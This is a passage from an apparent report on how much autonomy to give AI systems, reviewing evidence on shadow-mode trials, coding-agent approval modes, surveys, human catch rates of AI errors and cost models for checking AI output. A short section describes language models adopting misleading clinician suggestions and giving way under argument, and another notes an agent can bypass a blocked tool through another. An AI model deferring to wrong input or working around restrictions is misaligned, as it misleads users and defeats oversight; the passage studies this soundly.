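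The evidence for those two systems is thin, because one was evaluated in a user study and the other in interactive test environments. Zhao and colleagues grade evidence from E0, for an untested idea, to E4, for a comparison in live operation that measures both recovery and harm. A shadow-mode trial counts only as E3, and neither system reaches E4.

In one of their examples, a new release of payment software slowly fills a server's memory, payments slow down, and the checkout's automatic retries add to the load. An agent that restarts the server will shorten the delays, but the faulty release will still be running and the problem will return. In shadow mode, the agent would only recommend the restart, and nobody would learn how long the repair lasts.

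The review excluded products backed only by marketing claims, so commercial agents may have more autonomy than the 22 it included.

Developers at Zup Innovation, a Brazilian software company, use an in-house coding agent called CodeGen every day. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes its two modes. In approval mode, the agent can read files freely, but a developer must confirm every edit and command. In autonomous mode, it does both without asking. Developers start in approval mode and switch when they trust the agent, and Pinto and colleagues consider this gradual approach critical to the agent's adoption.

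A developer's trust is a much looser rule than Nolla's 95%. If 300 approved changes cause no problems, that rules out only error rates above about 1%, as with the shop's 300 clean cases, and by then the developer may be approving changes without reading them.

Zup also relies on technical limits. During development, the team repeatedly ran into dangers such as commands that delete files or force unauthorised changes into shared code. The company can now block the command tool entirely or only particular commands. It also learned that restricting one tool achieves little if the agent can do the same thing with another. CodeGen logs every action, and the team uses the logs to find recurring mistakes. The team has found this more effective than rewording the agent's instructions.

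### Who may let a system act alone

In coding and computer operations, the firm usually decides for itself whether a system may act alone. But the law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, and Doctronic could start only because a 2024 Utah law lets officials waive the state's rules for a trial. The waivers cover only state enforcement, and Holland & Knight notes that federal law still applies and that the agreements do not shield companies from liability.

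The federal Food and Drug Administration is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions. Some experts think Doctronic's AI now does this, and the company's executives wouldn't tell reporters whether they had sought the agency's permission, according to ABC News. Five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversee the Utah programme. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services, which would replace temporary waivers with a permanent system.

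The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems more than the professions that use them. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, makers will have to design those systems so that people can oversee and override them. For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so it doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

### Are firms extending autonomy or withdrawing it?

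Surveys put the share of firms that trust AI to act alone at anywhere from 6% to 98%, mainly because their questions differ. The lowest figure comes from a Harvard Business Review study sponsored by two technology vendors (Fortune, 2025), and the highest from a survey by the cloud company Caylent (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026). Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers a third survey, by the research firm Vanson Bourne. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the August results of the news site VentureBeat's poll of its own readers and panel members.

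| Reported by | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune | They fully trust agents with core business processes | 6% |
| Plumb | They already let some agents change live systems without human review | 32% |
| Help Net Security | Their team's AI can act within rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval | 54–59%, depending on the type of AI |
| Redmond Channel Partner | They would let agents change live systems under specific conditions | 98% |

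The third row includes older kinds of automation, such as programs that copy data between forms, which firms have long run without routine review. It also reflects what managers believe about their own teams. The last row covers what firms would accept with good enough safeguards, and few people would say that no safeguard could be enough.

VentureBeat's survey is more useful because it repeats the same question. The share of respondents who already allow some unreviewed changes or are building towards it within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August 2026. The August figure consists of 32% who already allow them and 24% who are building towards it. Of August's 140 respondents, 16% work at organisations that deploy no autonomous agents, so the 56% is based on about 118 people and has a margin of error of about nine points.

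VentureBeat surveyed a different self-selected group each month, and August's had more people with the final say on purchases. That difference doesn't explain the drop, because the share allowing or building towards unreviewed changes also fell among those people, from 88% to 61%. The share who expect to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. An earlier round, which Machine Learning Times reposted, had found two-thirds allowing or building towards unreviewed changes, so that share rose before it fell, and part of the swing may be noise.

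Bad experiences are a plausible reason for the fall, though nobody knows what caused it. Among respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail customers in the past year.

The broadest figures on customer service come from a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, which sells communications software. It found that 74% of their firms had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent, and 81% of those with the most mature controls, according to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. Better controls may help firms notice failures, or firms with better controls may run more agents. The survey counts firms that ever withdrew an agent, so it doesn't measure how often the agents made errors.

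### Will the stages get shorter?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the Princeton reliability study, expect high-stakes uses of AI to spread slowly. They argue that developers can improve a model quickly in the laboratory but can show that it is reliable on a road or in a hospital only by using it there. Using it widely without that evidence would be reckless, so each stage of deployment has to wait for evidence from the one before.

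Driverless cars are the longest-running precedent. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and for years its cars drove with a person ready to take over. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. Comparing its death rate with that of human drivers requires 300 million miles without a death. If Waymo's 450,000 weekly trips average five miles, its fleet would need about two and a half years to drive that far. A small fleet could not have collected that evidence, so Waymo had to expand its service based on weaker evidence, such as rates of less serious crashes.

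One objection to moving in stages is that competition will shorten them. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% of respondents said their firm must authorise AI projects faster to stay competitive, but 91% said its way of approving and monitoring AI needs to be more effective. SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026), a vendor's survey of 1,000 IT decision-makers, found that half feel pressure to keep investing in agents even when the value is hard to prove.

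So far, the slow view fits medicine and the competitive view fits coding, where a firm can drop a stage at any time. But competition also discourages firms from rushing when failures drive customers away, which may be why so many have withdrawn agents.

Medicine faces this pressure too. Nolla's doctors will check every prescription for 500 patients, compared with 1,250 at Doctronic, although the lower risk of acne creams may justify that. Doctronic has also talked to regulators in Arizona. Texas and Wyoming have programmes like Utah's, so a company that finds one state's stages too slow can apply to another.

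## Do people catch the system's errors?

When a system only drafts decisions, as with the refund for the faulty headphones, the outcome depends on whether the clerk notices its mistakes. His catch rate is the share of the system's errors that he notices. He can also overrule a draft that was right. Experiments have found that people often miss a system's errors and often overrule correct drafts.

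### People and AI together

The best-known example is still an early experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave some of them GPT-4. On 18 tasks within the model's range, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and received quality ratings about 40% higher. The experiment also included one task designed to fall just outside that range. Consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes containing details that changed what the figures meant. About 84% of the consultants without AI got the answer right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it.

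*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

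Trials with doctors and language models fit the second case. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than doctors using conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials. In one, doctors with GPT-4 handled patient-care tasks better but took longer. In the other, from 2026, doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but they didn't clearly beat the AI alone.

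These comparisons favour the AI partly because the test cases come with all the relevant facts written down. They also give little evidence of whether people catch individual errors, since a person can miss most of a system's mistakes and still gain from its good advice.

### Measured catch rates

To measure how often people catch errors, researchers need cases where they know the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggested ratings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion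 was right, but far fewer when it was wrong.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with a real language-model system. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answers with their sources, judged whether the sources supported those answers, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

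| Who was checking | Situation | Right answers despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | Any wrong suggestion | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | Any wrong suggestion | 45.5% |
| Physicians in dermatology | Any wrong answer from the system | 33.7% |
| | They had been right before seeing it | 64.6% |
| | They had been right, but thought a source supported the wrong answer | 34.8% |
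| | They had been right, and thought no source supported it | 92.0% |

The third row is calculated from the study's published counts. The system was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of these, the physician had been right beforehand and kept the right answer 31 times. In the other 44, the physician had been wrong too, and none of them found the right answer. So the physicians missed about two-thirds of the system's errors, mostly because they didn't know the answer either.

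The counts also imply that the system alone was right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points better than the physicians who used it. The study's design helped the physicians by making them commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A clerk who starts from a draft doesn't have that help, because he hasn't first formed an answer of his own.

Experience only partly protects people from the system's errors, as the radiologists show. Less experienced doctors also have the most to gain from its help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved their diagnoses of rare blood diseases but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

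Training people to use AI doesn't fully protect them from its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared AI-trained doctors who received error-free advice with others whose advice contained errors. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 14 points lower, according to a newsletter by Patel. Part of that gap comes from the error-free advice helping the first group, though Patel presents it as the harm done by AI. Comparing people with their own unaided performance measures the harm better. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals below what they achieved alone.

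The best result for human checking comes from a randomised trial in cardiology. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the answers from AMIE, a medical language model. They usually identified the fabrications, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they used the model. Many of the fabrications were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any fabrications they missed.

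### When people ignore good advice

Accepting bad advice is only half the problem. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid about 3,500 people online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and some also saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o that the statement was true.

| Who decides | Share of statements judged correctly |
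|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when it is confident; otherwise people, without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when it is confident; otherwise people, with its probability | 74.9% |

People who saw the AI's probability did slightly worse than if they had copied it every time. They improved on the AI when it was unsure, but overruled it too often when it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own research too much. In the first round, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

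Moehring and other colleagues found a different cause in an experiment with more than 225 radiologists, which he describes in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*. The radiologists used an X-ray tool that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, yet on average it didn't improve their accuracy. It helped when its predictions were confident, but when they were uncertain, the radiologists did worse than with no tool.

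The radiologists judged their own skill fairly well but gave the tool too little weight. They also treated its view as independent evidence, although it had examined the same X-ray. If a shadow on the film misleads both the radiologist and the tool, their agreement counts for much less than two separate opinions. The shop's clerk and the system read the same message from the customer, so their agreement has the same weakness. (The X-ray tool was an image classifier rather than a language model, so the figures themselves may not carry over.)

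### Two trials in Kenya

At Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, the AI checks the clinicians instead. A language model reads their typed notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. She credits the tool with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart problem she says she would otherwise have missed.

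Penda's first study, which had a shadow-mode comparison group, covered nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Independent doctors scored a random sample of visits without knowing which group each came from. Because they judged written records, part of the gain could come from better notes. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

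*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed up 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of cases with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. While the written records improved again, the trial found no significant benefit to patients, although it couldn't rule out a modest one.

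In the same trial, a panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the panel considered 71.6% of their responses unjustified. Since nearly all the alerts were sound, most of the unjustified responses must have involved good advice that clinicians didn't fully use.

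### Developers who misjudged the help

A person can catch most of a system's errors and still lose time doing so. In 2025 METR studied 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks, and the programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

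The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they weren't just approving whatever it wrote. They spent about 9% of their working time reviewing and cleaning up its output, on top of the time they spent writing requests and waiting. They also misjudged how much time the AI saved them, so a firm that evaluates a system by asking its users may wrongly conclude that it saves time.

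METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first study were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but neither result was statistically significant. METR considered the data unreliable because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the true gain is larger. The slowdown found in 2025 is therefore probably out of date, but programmers may still misjudge how AI affects their speed.

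### Why errors get through

Rare errors are easy to miss because people stop expecting them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

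If clerks behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of a better system's errors. A system that gets 10% of 1,000 refunds wrong would leave 16 uncaught errors, and one that gets 1% wrong would leave three. So a system that makes a tenth of the mistakes would cut the errors that reach the shop's customers only about fivefold. The real catch rates in the table above are much lower than the volunteers', probably because a wrong diagnosis or refusal has no distinctive look.

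Wrong answers from language models are also well written. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that the models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tests whether this makes people more credulous than they were with older software. The closest evidence comes from the dermatology study, where wrong answers were much harder to resist when a source seemed to support them. In a trial that *AI Consilium* describes, systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

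Time also affects whether people catch errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. Fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' study were paid for accuracy and could take as long as they liked, but they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave high confidence that it was true than when the AI was uncertain. Consultations at Penda typically last 11 minutes, and its developers found that advice was hard to use if it arrived after the clinician had explained the next steps to the patient.

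People may stop paying attention to a system that asks for it too often. During testing, Penda's tool sent too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories, and its developers relaxed the threshold because clinicians may start to ignore frequent alerts. Approval requests have the same problem. If a clerk gets 40 drafts every morning and 36 of them are fine, he soon learns that "accept" is nearly always the right button. Zup's programmers have the same incentive to stop reading when their coding agent is in approval mode.

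Finally, people may lose the skill they need to check the system. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of them before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the drop.

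The opposite happened at Penda. The share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the signals, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those who couldn't. Those who could see the signals were apparently learning to avoid the mistakes that triggered alerts. The results may differ because Penda's clinicians did the work first and then got feedback on it, whereas an AI that marks growths on the screen does part of the clinician's work.

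### Testing the remedies

**Showing confidence** helps a little. It raised fact-checkers' accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, and a version with only three confidence levels did equally well at 72.5%. But the probabilities they saw were well calibrated, and an agent's own estimate of its success often isn't. The radiologists' results suggest hiding the system's opinion when it is unsure. The shop could give the clerk a draft for confident cases and no draft for the others, so that he has to read the customer's message himself.

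**Letting the AI decide some cases alone** worked better than showing people its confidence. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI decided a little over half of the statements alone, and accuracy was 2.6 points higher than when people decided everything with its help. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated results for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged 86.4% of statements correctly by itself when it had web access. If people made every decision after seeing its probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of work would give people 13.9% of the statements and reach 86.7%, hardly better than the model alone. Both estimates assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, because no new experiment was run with people.

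The drawback is that nobody sees the errors the machine makes with high confidence. That may be acceptable for fact-checking, where all mistakes are equally serious, but it would be much less acceptable for a savant-like system that confidently refuses every late return of faulty goods.

**Seeding known errors** means slipping wrong drafts into the clerk's queue and counting how many he stops. Suppose the shop plants 20 in a month and he stops 12, a catch rate of 60%. If he also stopped 30 of the system's own errors, the system probably made about 50, and 20 reached customers. The estimate is rough, because with only 20 planted errors the true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would mean the system made between 37 and 83 errors. The planted errors also need to be as hard to spot as real ones, so a shadow-mode trial is a good source, since it records mistakes the system actually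 made.

Seeding may improve attention as well as measure it. In later experiments on the same kind of visual search, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback kept people alert when targets became rare again. This is less certain to work for written drafts, because a clerk can't find the errors in a refusal letter by scanning for a familiar shape.

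**Checking a random sample** stops few errors, as with Utah's monthly checks, but it lets the shop estimate how many get past its clerk. The clerk's own impression isn't a reliable guide to this. Penda learned how often its clinicians mishandled valid alerts only because outside experts reviewed a sample.

**Feedback to the checkers** has some of the best field evidence. In the first month of Penda's 2025 study, clinicians who could see the tool's alerts left problems unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't, in 35% to 40% of visits. Penda then made the tool faster, sent colleagues to coach the clinicians, and told each clinician how their record compared with others'. Their unresolved share fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at 40%. In the later randomised trial, clinicians got no extra incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason they fully followed so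 few alerts. Feedback like this teaches people to take good advice, but the shop would also need to teach its clerk to refuse bad advice.

### Would a worse or less agreeable AI keep people alert?

Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes an argument by the economist Susan Athey and her colleagues that a firm might do better with an imperfect AI. People put effort into a decision when they expect their effort to change the outcome. When the AI is very good, they have little reason to pay attention, so the firm can lose more from their reduced effort than it gains from improving the AI. An AI that errs often enough may keep them paying attention. Where people have the final say but little motivation, the best design may even be an AI whose proposals they dislike, because they then have to find good reasons to overrule it.

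This is a theoretical model, and experiments have given mixed results. Agarwal and colleagues report that in Dell'Acqua's earlier work with recruiters, more precise AI advice cut people's effort by nearly 40%, and overall accuracy was higher with the less precise advice. When they looked for the same effect among their own fact-checkers, effort fell by only about 10%, and the better information more than made up for the lost effort. So a firm would need to test its own staff before choosing a weaker system to keep them attentive, and to weigh any gain in attention against the weaker system's extra errors.

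Making the AI less agreeable looks more promising than making it less accurate. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested eight language models on 61 published medical cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning in the prompt. A model's list of possible diagnoses shared at least three items with the clinician's in 65.8% of simulations without that reasoning and 93.5% with it. Models adopted misleading suggestions as well as expert ones, and some gave way easily when the simulated clinician argued with them.

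A doctor who tells the model her suspicion before asking for its opinion may therefore hear her own view repeated and mistake it for confirmation. Letting the models reason for longer reduced their repetition of harmful suggestions by 58% to 84%, depending on severity. A simpler precaution is for the doctor and the model each to record an answer before seeing the other's. The shop can do the same with refunds, but the clerk must then decide every case himself, as he does in shadow mode.

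## How reliable must a system be before it pays?

If a shop's clerk still decides every refund, the shop pays for the system on top of all his labour. To make money from the system, the shop must save more on the tasks the system gets right than it spends on checking, redoing failures and unnoticed errors. A system that is right half the time can do this, while one that is right 95% of the time can lose money if its mistakes are expensive.

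### The cost of letting the system try

Suppose the system attempts a task and a clerk checks the result. If he notices an error, he does the task himself from the beginning. If he misses it, the shop bears the loss. The expected cost per task is

a + v + (1 − p)(dH + (1 − d)L)

where a is the cost of the attempt, v the cost of the check, p the system's success rate, d the clerk's catch rate, H the cost of a person doing the task, and L the loss from a missed error. Every task costs a + v. A share 1 − p of the attempts fail, and each failure costs H if the clerk catches it and L if he doesn't.

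Suppose a refund request costs 2 cents for the system to attempt, 10 cents for a clerk to check, and 100 cents for the clerk to handle himself, and a wrong decision that reaches the customer costs 500 cents. If the system is right half the time and the clerk catches and redoes every error, the average cost is 2 + 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 62 cents, compared with 100 cents for the clerk alone. If he catches 80% of the errors, the average is 102 cents, and the shop would do slightly better without the system. If nobody checks, it is 252 cents.

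| Success rate | No check | Check catches 80% of errors | Check catches every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 402 | 156 | 92 |
| 50% | 252 | 102 | 62 |
| 80% | 102 | 48 | 32 |
| 95% | 27 | 21 | 17 |
| 99% | 7 | 14 | 13 |

With an 80% catch rate, the shop should leave the work to the clerk if the system's success rate is below about 51%, and use the system with checks between 51% and 96.9%. Above 96.9%, the check costs more than it saves. Without any check, the system beats the clerk once it is right more than 80.4% of the time, but between 80.4% and 96.9% the shop would still save money by checking. In general, a check is worth its price if

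(1 − p) × d × (L − H) > v

The left side is the share of tasks in which the clerk catches an error, multiplied by what he saves each time.

This comparison favors the clerk because it assumes he never makes a mistake. If he gets 3% of requests wrong, his average cost per request is 100 + 0.03 × 500 = 115 cents. The tasks he redoes also cost 115 cents each, so the system with an 80% catch rate now costs 108 cents at p = 0.5. It is therefore cheaper than the clerk, not more expensive as in the earlier comparison.

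The formula also leaves out correct drafts that the clerk overrules, a mistake people often make. If he redoes one correct draft in ten, the cost rises from 108 cents to about 114, and the advantage nearly disappears.

Retrying after a rejected draft saves money if the checks are reliable, since another attempt and check together cost 12 cents. If the checks are perfect and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the shop needs two attempts on average and pays 24 cents per task. If the clerk catches only 80% of errors, retrying until he accepts a draft costs 103 cents, because each new attempt is another chance for an error to get past him. Having him take over after the first rejected draft costs slightly less, 102 cents, if he makes no mistakes himself. Savant-like systems also tend to repeat their mistakes, which makes retries worth even less.

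### When a low success rate is good enough

If checks catch everything, the system beats an error-free person whenever

p > (a + v) / H

The threshold is 12% in the refund example. It can be far below 1% for a mathematical proof that a computer can check at almost no cost, because a mathematician's time is expensive and a failed attempt does no harm.

A less reliable system needs a better checker. In the refund example, a system that is right 20% of the time beats the clerk working alone only if he catches at least 97.5% of its errors. He must catch at least 81% if the system is right half the time, and only 15% if it is right 80% of the time. The physicians in the dermatology study caught about a third of the system's errors. If the clerk caught the same share, the system would have to be right about 76% of the time to beat him working alone.

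A system with a low success rate can therefore be worth using, but only if checks on its work are quick and reliable. In office work they often aren't, since checking a report can mean rereading the documents it is based on.

### OpenAI's estimate for office work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) estimated most of these quantities for professional work in *GDPval*. They asked people from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn real pieces of their work into 1,320 tasks. A task might be to produce a legal document, a spreadsheet or an engineering drawing, and takes an expert about seven hours on average.

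For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled results, at least one of them by a person. The comparison wasn't fully blind, because some models have a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the models in the original study, matching or beating the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

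Patwardhan and colleagues then estimated the savings from letting a model try first. An expert reviews the model's work and does the task herself if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R the review time and w the share of results that the experts accepted. This is the refund formula with a perfect check. On average, an expert needed 404 minutes ($361 at median wages) to do a task and 109 minutes ($86) to review a result.

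| Model | Share accepted | Speed, one try and then redo | Speed, retry until accepted | Cost saving, one try and then redo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.90× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.18× |

A value below 1 means the expert would have done better without the model. The break-even point for time is about 109/404, or 27%, so GPT-4o wastes time and o4-mini barely saves any. GPT-5 produced its results 90 times faster than the experts, but the gain shrinks to 12% after counting the time spent on review and redoing work.

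That saving of about 44 minutes per task could easily disappear, because the formula doesn't count the time it takes to write a prompt containing the full context, as each of these did. An expert who spent 44 minutes writing the prompt would save nothing. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context.

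Some of the assumptions bias the estimate against the model. An expert who rejects a draft can explain what is wrong before the next attempt, and she gets faster at reviewing with practice. People's work usually needs review too, but the formula counts review only for the model's work. Counting every result worse than an expert's as a failure is also strict. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing results, they most often rated them acceptable but weaker than the human version, and in about 23% of ratings they preferred GPT-5's result. They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic. If only those needed redoing, GPT-5 would have failed on about 18% of all tasks, and the expert would have worked about 2.2 times as fast.

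The catastrophic failures are rare, but they could cancel the savings from using GPT-5. They include wrong diagnoses, insults to customers and advice to commit fraud, and made up about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or roughly one result in 55. If reviewers miss one in five of these and catch every other failure, about one task in 270 ends in a catastrophe. GPT-5 saves about $54 per task, so the saving disappears if the average catastrophe costs more than about $15,000. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

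The study also doesn't show that experts' checks are nearly perfect. Two experts agreed on a comparison only 71% of the time, even though they could see a professional's version beside the model's. In ordinary use, the reviewer has only the draft. Having less to read probably shortens the review, but errors are harder to notice with nothing to compare against.

### The newer scores

Models have since improved a lot. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the experts in 84.9% of comparisons, GPT-5.4 in 83.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.3%. The research group Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also has a measure based on wins.

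If an expert still needed 109 minutes to review each result, a model whose work she accepted 84.9% of the time would make her about 2.3 times as fast, and one that never failed would make her only 3.6 times as fast. At GPT-5's success rate, she would spend most of her time redoing failed work, but at 84.9% she would spend nearly twice as long reviewing as redoing. Further gains in the success rate could therefore save only about an hour per task, and larger savings would require shorter reviews.

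She could skip the review, but she would be betting that L is small. If she normally catches 80% of failures, skipping the review saves $86 per task but pays only if the average failure costs less than about $1,070, three times the price of the task. A weak slide deck might cost less than that, but a wrong tax filing could easily cost more.

It is hard to say how the newest models compare with people on these tasks. OpenAI did not list GDPval among the professional tests in its launch tables for GPT-6 Astra. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version, which compares models with each other. Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means its result should win about 44% of comparisons with Sol's. Astra may have done less work, since it took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5.

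Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first on a later version of the test, with 1866 points. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 1600 points to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model. Opus 5.5 should therefore win about 82% of comparisons with that model, but that rate doesn't show how often it would satisfy an accountant. A Google model judged the comparisons in the first version of the test, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

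The value of p depends as much on the standard of success as on the model. On another Artificial Analysis test, made up of questions about professional documents, Astra met every criterion on only 31% of attempts. A firm that needs every detail right should expect a much lower p than one that needs a decent first draft.

### When the average misleads

GDPval's scores also average over occupations and task lengths. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and that some sectors had low scores for every model. The economist Joshua Gans has worked out when such an average misleads a buyer. According to Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a firm loses more than the benchmark suggests exactly when the tasks it uses most are the ones the system handles worst. The gap between the two losses is

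Σ (uᵢ − bᵢ) ℓᵢ

where uᵢ is the share of task type i in the firm's work, bᵢ its share in the benchmark, and ℓᵢ the system's average loss on it. The gap can also be negative, in which case the benchmark makes a useful system look bad.

Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of three kinds of refund request, and two shops consider using the same system without checks.

| | System's error rate | Share in benchmark | Share at clothes shop | Share at headphone shop |
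|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parcels | 2% | 33% | 80% | 30% |
| Late returns | 10% | 33% | 15% | 30% |
| Late returns of faulty goods | 60% | 33% | 5% | 40% |
| **Average error rate** | | 24% | 6.1% | 27.6% |
| **Cost per request, in cents** | | 122 | 33 | 140 |

A clerk costs 100 cents, so both shops would reject the system if they relied on the benchmark. The headphone shop would be right, but the clothes shop would miss a saving of two-thirds. Gans concludes that suppliers should publish scores by task category, so each firm can reweight them for its own work. He also argues that better information about a firm's own tasks changes which improvements are worth paying for. Cutting the error rate on faulty goods from 60% to 20% would save the headphone shop 80 cents per request and the clothes shop only 10.

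Even without that improvement, the headphone shop can cut its average cost from 140 cents to 59 by sending faulty late returns to a clerk and letting the system handle everything else. The difficulty is recognising those returns, since a customer may mention the fault only halfway through her message.

The blog post *On Jaggedness* (2026) makes a similar point with what economists call an O-ring model of production, in which the output is the product of the quality of every step, so one bad step can spoil the whole output. Suppose a job has three steps. A person gets them right 90%, 90% and 95% of the time, and a system 99%, 99% and 40%. The person finishes the whole job correctly 77% of the time and the system 39%. If each does the steps they are better at, the job comes out right 93% of the time. A system that got every step right 79% of the time would have the same average, but it would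 add nothing, because the person is better at every step.

A system's uneven ability is an advantage for a firm that can cheaply separate a job's steps and assign each one correctly. If the steps the system does well and badly are too closely mixed to separate, the firm has to hand over the whole job or none of it, and gains little. *On Jaggedness* predicts that firms will reorganise jobs to make the steps easier to separate.

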